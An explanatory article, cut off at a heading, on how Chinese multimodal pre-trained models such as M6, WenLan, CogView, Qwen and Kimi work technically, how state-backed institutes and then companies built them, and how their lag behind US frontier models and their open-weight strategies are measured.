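# China's multimodal pre-trained models and the race to match the US frontier

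## What is a multimodal pre-trained model, and what is the frontier?

A multimodal pre-trained model is a large neural network trained on a very large general dataset and then adapted to many tasks. "Multimodal" means it handles more than one modality, or kind of data, such as text, images, video or sound. A user can show such a model a photo of a receipt or an hour of video and ask about it in ordinary language.

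By the measure of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, every model at the frontier from 2023 through the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models followed some months behind. This raises the questions of how close the Chinese models have come, how anyone can tell, and how a close race affects safety work and regulation.

### A photograph and its caption

In 2021 researchers at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, built an early Chinese multimodal model called M6. Their paper, *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021), shows a few samples of the training data, including an encyclopedia photograph of a tortoise. The caption calls the animal a Guangdong tortoise and gives its zoological group and a second common name. The web has billions of such pairs of images and captions, and nobody has to label them by hand because the caption already describes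 the picture.

*Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, describes a later and simpler system for processing a pair like this. The system converts the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide, in 14 rows of 14. A separate program splits the caption into words and parts of words. Each patch and each word or word fragment is a token, the small unit of data that the model processes, and each token becomes a list of numbers. The image tokens and then the caption tokens form one sequence. A pair averages about 270 tokens, of which some 70 come from the caption.

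The sequence then passes through a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer has two steps. In the first, called attention, each token takes in information from other tokens. In the second, a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Fang and colleagues let each image token attend to all the other image tokens, but a caption token can attend only to the image and the caption tokens before it, so the model has to predict each caption token without seeing it.

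At every position in the caption the model gives a probability to each of the 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary. If the caption so far reads "the Guangdong", a good model puts a high probability on "tortoise", partly because of what the patches show. The training software scores the whole caption with a quantity called the loss, where t₁, t₂ and so on are the caption's tokens:

loss = −[log P(t₁ | image) + log P(t₂ | image, t₁) + log P(t₃ | image, t₁, t₂) + …]

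A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model assigned it one in a hundred. After each batch of pairs, the software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that produce the probabilities, in the direction that lowers the loss. This process is called pre-training. Fang and colleagues did it with a billion captioned images, going through the collection eight times. The network learns about tortoises, for example, without being given a definition, because that knowledge makes captions easier to predict.

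Their model is small, at 0.3 to 1.1 billion parameters, and provides vision for a larger one. After training, they discard its language parts and connect the rest to a large language model. The larger models learn from the same task, predicting the next token. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), developers convert image features into the format of text tokens, combine them with the text tokens, and leave the training objective unchanged.

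Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth as much, for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. Many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI has no estimate for Google's Gemini 2.5 models and labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

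A model fresh from pre-training continues whatever it is given, which doesn't by itself make it useful. M6 could name the Great Wall from a photograph when the request was phrased as a question followed by the word "Answer", but it could not reliably give colours or count objects. Further training, called post-training, makes the model more useful. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such procedure. The company trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist trained first on good worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to match the outputs of all the specialists. Training one model on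 the outputs of another is called distillation.

### Taking in and producing

The kind of model described so far takes in the tortoise image as patches and outputs only text, so it doesn't need to generate images. Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba launched in August 2026, is one example, accepting text, images and video and answering in text.

To let M6 generate images, Lin and colleagues used a second network that converts a picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed list and back again. They then fine-tuned M6 on 1.8 million product photographs with descriptions, training it to predict a photograph's codes from its description. Given a request for camouflage high heels in a military style, M6 predicted the codes one at a time, and the second network converted them into a picture of a shoe that was not on sale anywhere.

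Some models do both. The AI Track's *Alibaba Launches Qwen3 Max, a 1 Trillion Parameter AI Model* describes one from 2025, Qwen3-Omni, which takes in text, images, sound and video and produces text and speech. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other, so China's multimodal models can lead in one while trailing in the other.

### Total and active parameters

News reports usually introduce a model by its size, which can mean its total parameters or only the active ones. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion, about 4%, are active (Alibaba, 2026).

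In an ordinary, "dense" transformer every token uses every parameter. Qwen3.8-Max has a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel blocks called experts. A small learned component, the router, scores the experts for each token as it arrives. The token goes only to the few with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their results, weighted by score:

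output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + … (chosen experts only)

Here x is the token, E an expert's result and p the router's weight. According to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model's release, each of these layers holds 512 experts. Each token uses ten experts that the router picks and one that all tokens share. A patch of shell and the word "tortoise" may well go to different experts. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, since engineers don't assign the subjects and any specialization develops during training. The ten chosen experts are about 2% of the 512, but the active share of the whole model is higher because every token also goes through attention and the shared expert.

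The computation needed to run or train a model depends on its active parameters rather than its total. NVIDIA, which sells the chips and so has an interest in people running large models, says the cost of serving Qwen3.8-Max tracks its 95 billion active parameters. For training, a common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. DeepSeek pre-trained the larger of its V4 models, which has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 10²⁵ FLOP. A dense model of 1.6 trillion parameters would have needed more than thirty times as much, which is one reason developers short of chips like the sparse design.

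A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its parameters in memory, because any expert may be needed next. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max takes up 2.4 terabytes, far more than any single chip can hold, and NVIDIA demonstrates it on a rack of 72 processors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a smaller example, Mixtral 8x7B, whose router picks two of its eight experts. It needs about as much computation as a model with 13 billion parameters, but as much memory as one with 47 billion.

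A model's total and active parameter counts are not enough to predict how fast it runs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares an older Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, with a dense model of 4 billion. The mixture-of-experts model should have been slightly faster because it has fewer active parameters, but it produced 4,618 tokens a second against the dense model's 12,767 and used about 70 gigabytes of memory against 17. On 256 school mathematics problems, it scored 93.75% and the dense model 92.58%, a difference of three problems. The two models differ in more than their design, so the comparison does not show that mixture of experts caused the difference in speed.

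What a user pays also depends on how many tokens a model writes to finish a task. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger than Qwen3.8-Max in both total parameters (2.8 trillion) and active parameters (104 billion). Yet *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the average cost of a benchmark task at $0.86 for Kimi K3 and $1.13 for Qwen3.8-Max, which has low prices per token but writes a great many tokens. Daily Sabah quotes figures from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, that range from $0.03 for DeepSeek's V4-Flash to $3.15 for Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic.

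Total size is most misleading as a guide to ability. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, about one ninetieth of the flagship's total. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines nine sets of tasks, it scored 52 and the flagship scored 58. Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, had scored 47. Part of the smaller model's ability probably comes from the flagship, since the DeepLearning.AI article describes Qwen3.8-27B as distilled from it. The flagship's larger size did raise its score, though not in proportion.

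DeepSeek's pair gives a cleaner test, because the same company trained both models in the same way on nearly the same amount of text. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. It fell behind the larger model on tests of factual knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks, but matched it on several other multi-step tests and came close on reasoning problems when given more tokens to think with. A larger total seems to help a model store more facts, while much of its other performance depends on training and on how much computation it uses when answering. Across companies and years, parameter count is even less informative. M6's two large versions, a dense model with 10 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion, predicted text about equally well. The larger reached that level in roughly half the time or less, though Lin and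 colleagues warned that the comparison was not yet fair.

### Open weights, the frontier and the lag

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, also called weights, anyone may download and run. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, offers its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, for download under Alibaba's own licence. Companies above a certain size must credit the model, and those earning more than $50 million a year from selling it as a service need separate permission. The training data are private. A bigger limitation for anyone working with images is that the downloadable version handles only text, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. The version that processes images and video runs on Alibaba's servers, although the downloadable 27-billion-parameter model in the same family includes vision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading models.

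The frontier means the most capable publicly released models at a given date, excluding those that companies keep for internal use. In July 2026 Moonshot AI wrote in the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A model can also be closer to the frontier in one modality than in another. When Qwen3.8-Max came out, it ranked fifth on a leaderboard where people vote blind between two models' text answers, and second on the matching leaderboard for images.

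The lag is the time between the release of a frontier model and the rival country's first model of equal measured ability. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 on July 25. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored higher, 146.8, in mid-April. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models arrive in jumps and hardly ever tie. An analyst must therefore measure the lag from the frontier model that scored just below the new model, from the one that scored just above it, or from a smooth line drawn through all the frontier models. Here the first method gives a lag of four months and the second a little over three.

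Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. Its newer estimate, a four-month lag since January 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones from any country, but people often quote it as the gap between China and the United States.

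## How did Chinese institutes begin, and who builds the models now?

China's large pre-trained models began in universities and state-backed institutes. Companies now build the leading ones.

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a text model with 175 billion parameters. That autumn Tang Jie, a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, started a project called Wu Dao to train large models on Chinese as well as English data. In December Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released CPM, a text model with 2.6 billion parameters. The team had trained it in two weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a survey of 26 models for the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls CPM the country's first large-scale pre-trained model.

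Models that handle images followed in 2021, with M6 and WenLan in March and CogView in May. Each connects pictures to words in a different way, and developers still use versions of all three methods.

### M6: images and text in one transformer

Lin and colleagues, the M6 team at Alibaba and Tsinghua, first had to collect enough Chinese data. The Chinese Wikipedia, a common source for earlier Chinese models, contained only 1.6 GB of text, while OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 570 GB. They gathered 292 GB of text and 1.9 TB of images from encyclopedias, forums, web pages and online shops. About 84% of the tokens came from pages without pictures. They filtered out spam, garbled sentences, pornography and sentences with words related to certain political issues.

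Most multimodal systems of the time began with an object detector, a program that finds the separate objects in a picture. When Lin and colleagues ran one on a million product photographs, it found fewer than five objects in over 90% of them, and the objects often overlapped. They dropped the detector, cut each image into patches and used ResNet-50, an existing image network, to turn each patch into a list of numbers. A single transformer then processed these lists and the word tokens as one sequence.

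The sequence consists of the image patches, a damaged copy of the text, and the complete text. The software damages the copy by replacing one continuous stretch, about 15% of the text, with a single mark. The model can use all of the first two parts at once, and it predicts the complete text token by token, as with the tortoise caption.

M6 trains on different tasks depending on which parts of its input are left empty. Given only an image, it writes a caption. Given an image and a damaged caption, it uses the image to help restore the caption. Given only damaged text, it repairs the text, and given neither, it predicts the next word. A single mask token can replace any number of words, so the model must also learn to infer how many are missing.

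Lin and colleagues tested M6 on questions about images, with people grading the answers. A transformer they built as a baseline got 66.8% right, an M6 with 327 million parameters got 71.0%, and an M6 with 10 billion got 74.7%. The paper's introduction gives the larger model's gain over the baseline as 11.8%, which is a relative figure equal to 7.9 percentage points. The test set had only 200 samples, so the larger M6 got only about seven more answers right than the smaller one, too few to be sure that size helped. Even the larger model got fewer than half of the questions about numbers right.

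### WenLan: two encoders that learn to match

Much of the text on the web does not describe the picture next to it. Someone who posts a photograph of a day out with friends may write only "What a nice day!", which no model could predict from the image. A group at Renmin University of China therefore trained WenLan on an easier task, matching pictures with their text.

The first WenLan, from March 2021, had a billion parameters. In *Towards artificial general intelligence via a multimodal foundation model*, Fei, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe the second, also called BriVL, which has 5.3 billion. They collected 650 million pairs of images and Chinese texts from news sites, encyclopedias and social media, and filtered out only pornographic and sensitive material. According to Ding and Xiao, training BriVL took ten days on 112 Nvidia A100 chips.

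WenLan has two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder processes the whole picture and a grid of 36 pieces of it, and condenses the result into a list of numbers. The text encoder turns the text into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives a score, which should be high if the image and text belong together.

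During training the software compares an image with its own text and with many texts from other images. The loss is:

loss = −log [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …) ]

Here s is the score of the true text, s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the wrong ones, and τ is a chosen number that sets how much a difference in scores counts. Suppose τ is 0.1, the true text scores 0.5 and every wrong text scores 0.2. With three wrong texts, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. With a thousand, the fraction drops to 0.02 and the loss rises to 3.9. Having many wrong texts therefore pushes the encoders to make finer distinctions. The software also compares each text with many images in the same way.

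OpenAI's CLIP, an earlier model of the same design, takes its mismatched texts from the current batch, so it needs very large batches and a lot of chip memory. Fei and colleagues instead kept a queue of the lists of numbers that encoders produced for earlier batches. But the encoders change at every training step, and lists from an old encoder don't compare well with lists from a new one. The team therefore made the queue's lists with a second copy of each encoder, which changes slowly because it mixes in only a share of the main encoder's parameters at each step.

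Separate encoders also reduce the computation needed for searching. In one test, Fei and colleagues matched 10,000 images with 50,000 captions. A network like M6, which processes image and text together, would have to process all 500 million pairs. WenLan processes each image and each caption once, 60,000 items in all, and then only compares the resulting lists of numbers.

After further training on a set of captioned images, WenLan ranked a correct caption first for 45.6% of the test images, compared with 36.0% for the same network without the 650 million web pairs. On multiple-choice questions about pictures, pre-training raised the score from 72.2% to 80.7%. These are solid gains, but they are weak support for the paper's claim to have made a "transformative stride" towards artificial general intelligence, since WenLan learned only to match images with text and could not write a caption.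 To produce a picture from text, Fei and colleagues took a separate image generator and repeatedly adjusted its input until WenLan's list of numbers for the image matched its list for the text.

### CogView: pictures as a sequence of codes

CogView, from Tsinghua, Alibaba and BAAI, produces a picture from a caption. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *CogView*, trained it in two stages. (Ming Ding of the CogView team is a different person from Jeffrey Ding of the survey.)

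The first stage turns images into something like words. One network compresses a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid and replaces each cell with the nearest entry in a list of 8,192 codes. The image becomes 1,024 codes, each covering roughly 8 by 8 pixels. A second network rebuilds the image from the codes, slightly blurred.

In the second stage, a transformer with 4 billion parameters reads the caption's tokens and then the image's codes, and learns to predict each token from those before it. The loss is the next-token loss from the tortoise example, applied to both words and codes. Given a new caption, the transformer generates an image the way M6 generated its shoes, choosing one code after another.

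M6, however, learned the image codes only in later fine-tuning. The CogView team trained on codes from the beginning, with 30 million captioned images of all kinds. In their small experiments, a model not trained to predict the caption drew pictures unrelated to it. The team had expected the text part of the loss to matter little, as OpenAI had suggested for its image generator, DALL-E. They guess that learning to predict text builds up knowledge that the model then uses for images.

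The hardest part was keeping the training from crashing. To save memory, the chips stored numbers in a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values much above 65,000. In the deep layers, values grew to between 10,000 and 100,000, and a standard transformer of this size failed within a thousand steps. The team was able to finish training after adding an operation at the end of each block to bring values back into range and reordering some calculations so that a division comes before a multiplication.

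The team trained CogView on 512 V100 chips for 144,000 steps of 6,144 sequences each. The model processed nearly a trillion tokens and went through each captioned image about 29 times. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 2.7 × 10²² that Ding and Xiao list. Training GPT-3 took about twelve times as much computation.

CogView beat DALL-E on FID, a measure that compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. The comparison used blurred photographs, so it is a poor test of fine detail. The team also published the code and describes CogView as the first large open-source transformer for making images from text.

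### Zidong Taichu and sound

In September 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's national research academy, announced Zidong Taichu, a model with 100 billion parameters. Ding and Xiao list it as the first pre-trained model in the world to combine images, language and audio. The Academy trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, while nearly all the other models in the survey ran on Nvidia's.

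Two months earlier the Academy's Institute of Automation had described a design of this kind. *OPT* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used three encoders, one each for images, text and audio, and a fourth network that related their outputs. Two further networks then wrote text or drew an image, so the model could take in sound but not produce it. Liu and colleagues trained it on matched sets of an image, a text and a recording, starting from Open Images, a public collection of photographs. Such sets are much harder to find than captioned pictures, and the web does not contain hundreds of millions of them.

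### The state-backed institutes

The Chinese government had usually paid for research through grants from a national science foundation. Large models need hundreds of chips, a lot of data and many engineers at once, and few grants would cover that. Ding and Xiao identify three government-sponsored institutes that instead brought the money, people and computers together.

BAAI opened in November 2018 as a nonprofit, with the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government among its sponsors. It brought together researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with senior people from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. Ding and Xiao describe it as the most ambitious Chinese effort aimed openly at artificial general intelligence. Wu Dao became BAAI's main project. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language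 AI* reports that Tang led a team of more than a hundred researchers from four institutions.

The Zhejiang provincial government set up Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba, which is also based in the city. Peng Cheng Lab started in Shenzhen in 2018 with backing from Guangdong province, and it contributed mostly computing. When the search company Baidu trained a text model with 260 billion parameters in 2021, it used its own Nvidia chips together with Huawei chips at Peng Cheng Lab.

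The clearest case of institutions pooling resources is BaGuaLu, from April 2022. Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab trained this mixture-of-experts model on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer with Chinese processors at the national computing centre in Wuxi. The version they trained had 14.5 trillion parameters, about eighty times as many as GPT-3, though nobody considered it eighty times as capable. They also showed that the system could handle up to 174 trillion parameters.

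Ding and Xiao list BAAI as a developer of nine of their 26 models, and at least one of the three institutes as a developer of eleven. Seven came from companies alone, namely Alibaba, Baidu and the server maker Inspur. Six people, including Tang, are named on both the M6 and CogView papers, so there was little separation between institutes, universities and companies from the start, and Alibaba's researchers gained experience on both projects.

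Large collaborations also caused problems. In 2022 BAAI published a literature review of about 200 pages with nearly a hundred coauthors, and readers found plagiarism in more than ten sections. BAAI admitted fault. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the writing to graduate students, some with only a week to finish a section.

### Wu Dao 2.0

At its annual conference in June 2021, BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, which it said had 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as GPT-3 and slightly more than the record at the time, the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the model "both gigantic and smart". Tsinghua introduced Hua Zhibing, a virtual student that ran on Wu Dao and could compose music and answer questions.

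Western outlets repeated the number with little scrutiny. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* reported that the model could seemingly do everything GPT-3 could and more. It also said BAAI had trained the model "on 1.75 trillion parameters", which confuses the model's size with the amount of training data. TechRadar's *China outstrips GPT-3 with even more ambitious AI language model* put the training data at 4.9 TB of text and images.

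Ding and Xiao concluded that the press had overhyped Wu Dao 2.0. It was a family of models rather than one model that could write, draw and predict the shapes of proteins. The family included the text model CPM-2, WenLan, CogView and M6, each with its own design and training data. The largest version of CPM-2 had 198 billion parameters, M6 had 100 billion, WenLan 5.3 billion and CogView 4 billion, which together is less than a fifth of 1.75 trillion. Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so nobody outside the project could judge what it could do.

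A model of that size probably did exist. Tang and Jiaao He, a PhD student in computer systems, told Zeta Alpha (2021) that the project depended on FastMoE, software they had written for training mixture-of-experts models. Google's version required Google's own chips, but FastMoE ran on ordinary Nvidia ones. It was up to 47 times faster than processing tokens one by one. Tang was much more modest than the headlines, saying in the same interview that extra parameters from a mixture of experts do not guarantee better performance.

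He also said in a podcast interview with the journalist Craig Smith, published as *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), that his team had not compared Wu Dao with GPT-3 because it could not get access to GPT-3. The largest model was too expensive to put online, so partner companies copied it onto hard disks. In June 2021 the team had trained a model with 100 trillion parameters to prove that it could be done, but stopped long before the model had finished learning. A model can therefore reach a high parameter count without being useful. Alibaba's M6-10T passed 10 trillion parameters that October.

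Still, the parts of Wu Dao were real research. CogView, WenLan and CPM-2 have papers with methods and results, and Tang says the project published more than twenty smaller models that anyone could use.

### How the lead passed to companies

Tang and his team had already founded a start-up, Zhipu AI, to turn their work into products. In August 2022 Tsinghua, BAAI and Zhipu released GLM-130B, a Chinese and English text model trained on 96 A100 chips for two months. Zhipu now calls itself Z.ai and remains one of the better-known Chinese developers. In January 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company.

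Three months after GLM-130B came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the contest moved to products with many millions of users. Training also became far more expensive as models used more computation. Ding and Xiao estimate that training GLM-130B took 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max of 2025, more than three hundred times as much. Unlike a university, a company with a large cloud business can pay for that much computation and use the resulting model.

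DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and ByteDance are central today but do not appear among the developers of the 26 models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models and describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese companies have unusually mixed origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for almost a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

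DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are smaller companies than Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, but Gul's description of them as minor players is misleading about their models. At its release, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max ranked below Moonshot's Kimi K3 on overall ability. Different companies also lead in different modalities. ByteDance's Seedance is among the strongest video generators in the world, and Alibaba has the broadest range of models that take in images, video and sound.

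The institutes still do research, often on ideas that companies then take up or compete with, though none of the models described here is a product on the scale of Qwen. BAAI's Emu3, from 2024, extends CogView's method to video. It turns text, images and video into tokens and uses one transformer to predict the next token. Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute, publishes the InternVL models, which anyone can download. They take in images and text and answer in text. The Institute of Automation released a second version of Taichu in 2023 that added video, sensor signals and three-dimensional data.

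The government has gone from helping to build models to lowering the cost of what model builders and their customers need. Luong describes provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou that offer to cut data centres' power bills by as much as half, often where the centres run Chinese chips, and programmes that subsidise companies' access to existing models. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* contrasts hundreds of billions in state funding for chipmaking with very little for the laboratories that train models.

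### Open weights and closed flagships

Open release began at the institutes, where researchers published code and models because that was normal in science. Tang told Smith that his team was building science for the whole world. Companies later adopted the practice for their own reasons.

Alibaba began publishing Qwen models in 2023 under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. The free models earn nothing directly, but they may bring customers to its cloud business. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run a small Qwen model on their own machines also need cloud computing when they launch a product. Jordamøn (2026) reports in *The open-source runway* that AI-related revenue at Alibaba Cloud had grown by more than 100% a year for nine quarters in a row. That growth has other causes too, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of it came from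 open models.

Releasing open models brings a small company attention. DeepSeek was little known abroad until it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* lists other benefits. Chinese customers often refuse to pay for software, so a company gives up less by making it free. Open models also weaken the advantage American companies hope to gain by spending on computing, because customers can get something nearly as good for much less. Each laboratory can also build on the others' work. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, based one of its models partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

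The strategy worked, as measured by use. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, cites figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In the six months to August 2026, people and programs downloaded Qwen models 3 billion times, Google's open models 418 million times and Meta's 227 million times. One developer's software may download the same model repeatedly, so these figures overstate the number of users, but the gap is so wide that the ranking is hard to doubt.

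However, giving models away doesn't pay for training the next one. According to ChinaTalk, this is the main reason several companies began to close their best models. It also points to the difference in funding between US and Chinese laboratories. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son has put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese laboratories. Investors from the Gulf states have put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic and around $100 million into the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu.

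Alibaba is the best example of the change because it had given away the most. It kept the weights of its Max models private before it did the same with its multimodal models. Jordamøn dates the turn to September 2025, when Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, but earlier Max models had been closed too, and that same month Alibaba opened two strong multimodal models, Qwen3-VL for images and video and Qwen3-Omni, which also handles sound. Its Wan video generators were open up to version 2.2 and have been closed since version 2.5. In spring 2026 it released Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus and an image generator within three days, all without weights.

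Others did much the same. ChinaTalk lists closed models from Z.ai, Tencent and Baidu, and notes that Seedance and Kuaishou's video generator, Kling, are also closed. Video has been more closed than the rest of the industry, and people pay for it directly.

Only weeks before, Luong had written that China had gone "all in" on open source. Both accounts were partly right. In August 2026 Alibaba announced it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and Quartz (2026) reported that it had never opened a model that large. Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that MiniMax promised to open a new model in the same week. Alibaba requires large sellers of the Qwen model to get separate permission. This protects the income it most needs, because otherwise a rival cloud company could run the same model and undercut its price.

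On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as its predecessor, and accepts text, images and video. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships, but of the recent ones only Qwen3.8-Max was open. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, from DeepLearning.AI, had already described closed weights as usual for Alibaba's top models since late 2025.

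Qwen4-Max is closed, but it is cheaper than Qwen3.8-Max, the open model it replaced. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, down from $2 and $6. Both prices fell by a quarter, and the number of active parameters fell by about as much, from 95 billion to 71 billion, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. Alibaba seems to have passed the saving on to its customers, and a company that closes a model has little choice when it has dozens of rivals. Alibaba has promised to open smaller Qwen4 models soon, without naming a size or a date.

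## How do today's Chinese models take in images, video and sound?

Today's Chinese models largely combine methods from 2021. A typical model has a separate image encoder, as WenLan did, and processes the encoder's output together with the words in one transformer, as M6 did. Moonshot AI's Kimi models are a good example because the company publishes the weights and much of the design.

### One photograph, from pixels to answer

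Suppose a user sends Kimi K3 the tortoise photograph at 1,120 by 840 pixels and asks which animal it shows. The picture goes first to the image encoder, usually called the vision encoder. AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a repackaging of K3's encoder by outside developers, gives the encoder's settings. The encoder has about 401 million parameters, roughly one seven-thousandth of the whole model.

The software cuts the photograph into 4,800 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, arranged in 60 rows of 80. Fang and colleagues shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which made the small print on a receipt unreadable. K3 keeps a picture's original resolution up to about 3,584 by 3,584 pixels.

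The patches pass through 27 layers, in which each patch attends to all the others, so the numbers for a patch of shell also depend on the legs and the grass around it. The encoder outputs 1,024 numbers for each patch.

Sending 4,800 tokens to the language model for one photograph would be expensive. K3 therefore joins the lists of each square of four neighbouring patches end to end, making one token of 4,096 numbers that covers 28 by 28 pixels:

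tokens = (840 / 28) × (1,120 / 28) = 30 × 40 = 1,200

The largest picture Kimi K3 accepts comes to 16,384 tokens. At the model's launch price of $3 per million input tokens, that picture costs about five cents and the tortoise picture about a third of a cent.

The merged tokens are still not in a form that the language model can use, because its own tokens are lists of a different length. A small network called the projector converts them:

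h = W₂ f(W₁ v)

Here v is the merged list, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned numbers, and f is a simple function applied between the two multiplications. Without f, a single multiplication could replace both. The result, h, is as long as the list for a word, which is 5,120 numbers in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, according to Qwen's description of the model.

The 1,200 image tokens and the question's tokens now form one sequence, and the language model predicts the answer token by token. The image tokens have no entries in the model's vocabulary, so a model built this way can take in a picture but cannot output one.

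The encoder's last layer may have lost fine detail that earlier layers still carried. To recover it, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a method called DeepStack, which adds outputs from several encoder layers to the language model's early layers without lengthening the sequence (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In the paper that introduced the method, *DeepStack* (2024), it beat the model it was built on in tests with charts, documents and infographics, where small print matters most.

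### Position codes

A transformer has no built-in way to tell which token comes first, or which patch lies above which. Most current models supply this information by rotation. The software treats a token's list as many pairs of numbers, each pair a point on a plane, and turns each point by an angle that grows with the token's position. When attention compares two tokens, one pair contributes:

score = r₁ r₂ cos(φ + ω(p₁ − p₂))

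The r's are the points' distances from the centre, φ is the angle between them before rotation, p₁ and p₂ are the positions, and ω is the speed of rotation. The positions matter only through their difference. A pair with ω = 1 returns to its starting angle after about six positions, so it separates close neighbours, but distant tokens can end up at nearly the same angle. A pair with ω = 0.001 takes more than 6,000 positions to return, so it separates distant tokens but barely separates close neighbours. Models therefore use a range of speeds.

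A word needs only one position, but a patch of video needs three, for height, width and time. The simple solution gives each its own block of pairs, but then each gets only part of the range of rotation speeds. Qwen3-VL assigns the pairs in turn to time, height and width, so all three get fast and slow rotations. DeepInfra's *Qwen3 VL 8B Thinking*, which copies Alibaba's description of the model, credits this with better reasoning over long videos.

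Qwen3-VL also labels the tokens for each group of frames with the time, written as ordinary text such as "12.5 seconds". Earlier versions recorded time through rotation alone. If a user asks when the tortoise reaches the water, the model can now copy the answer from a nearby label.

### A minute of video

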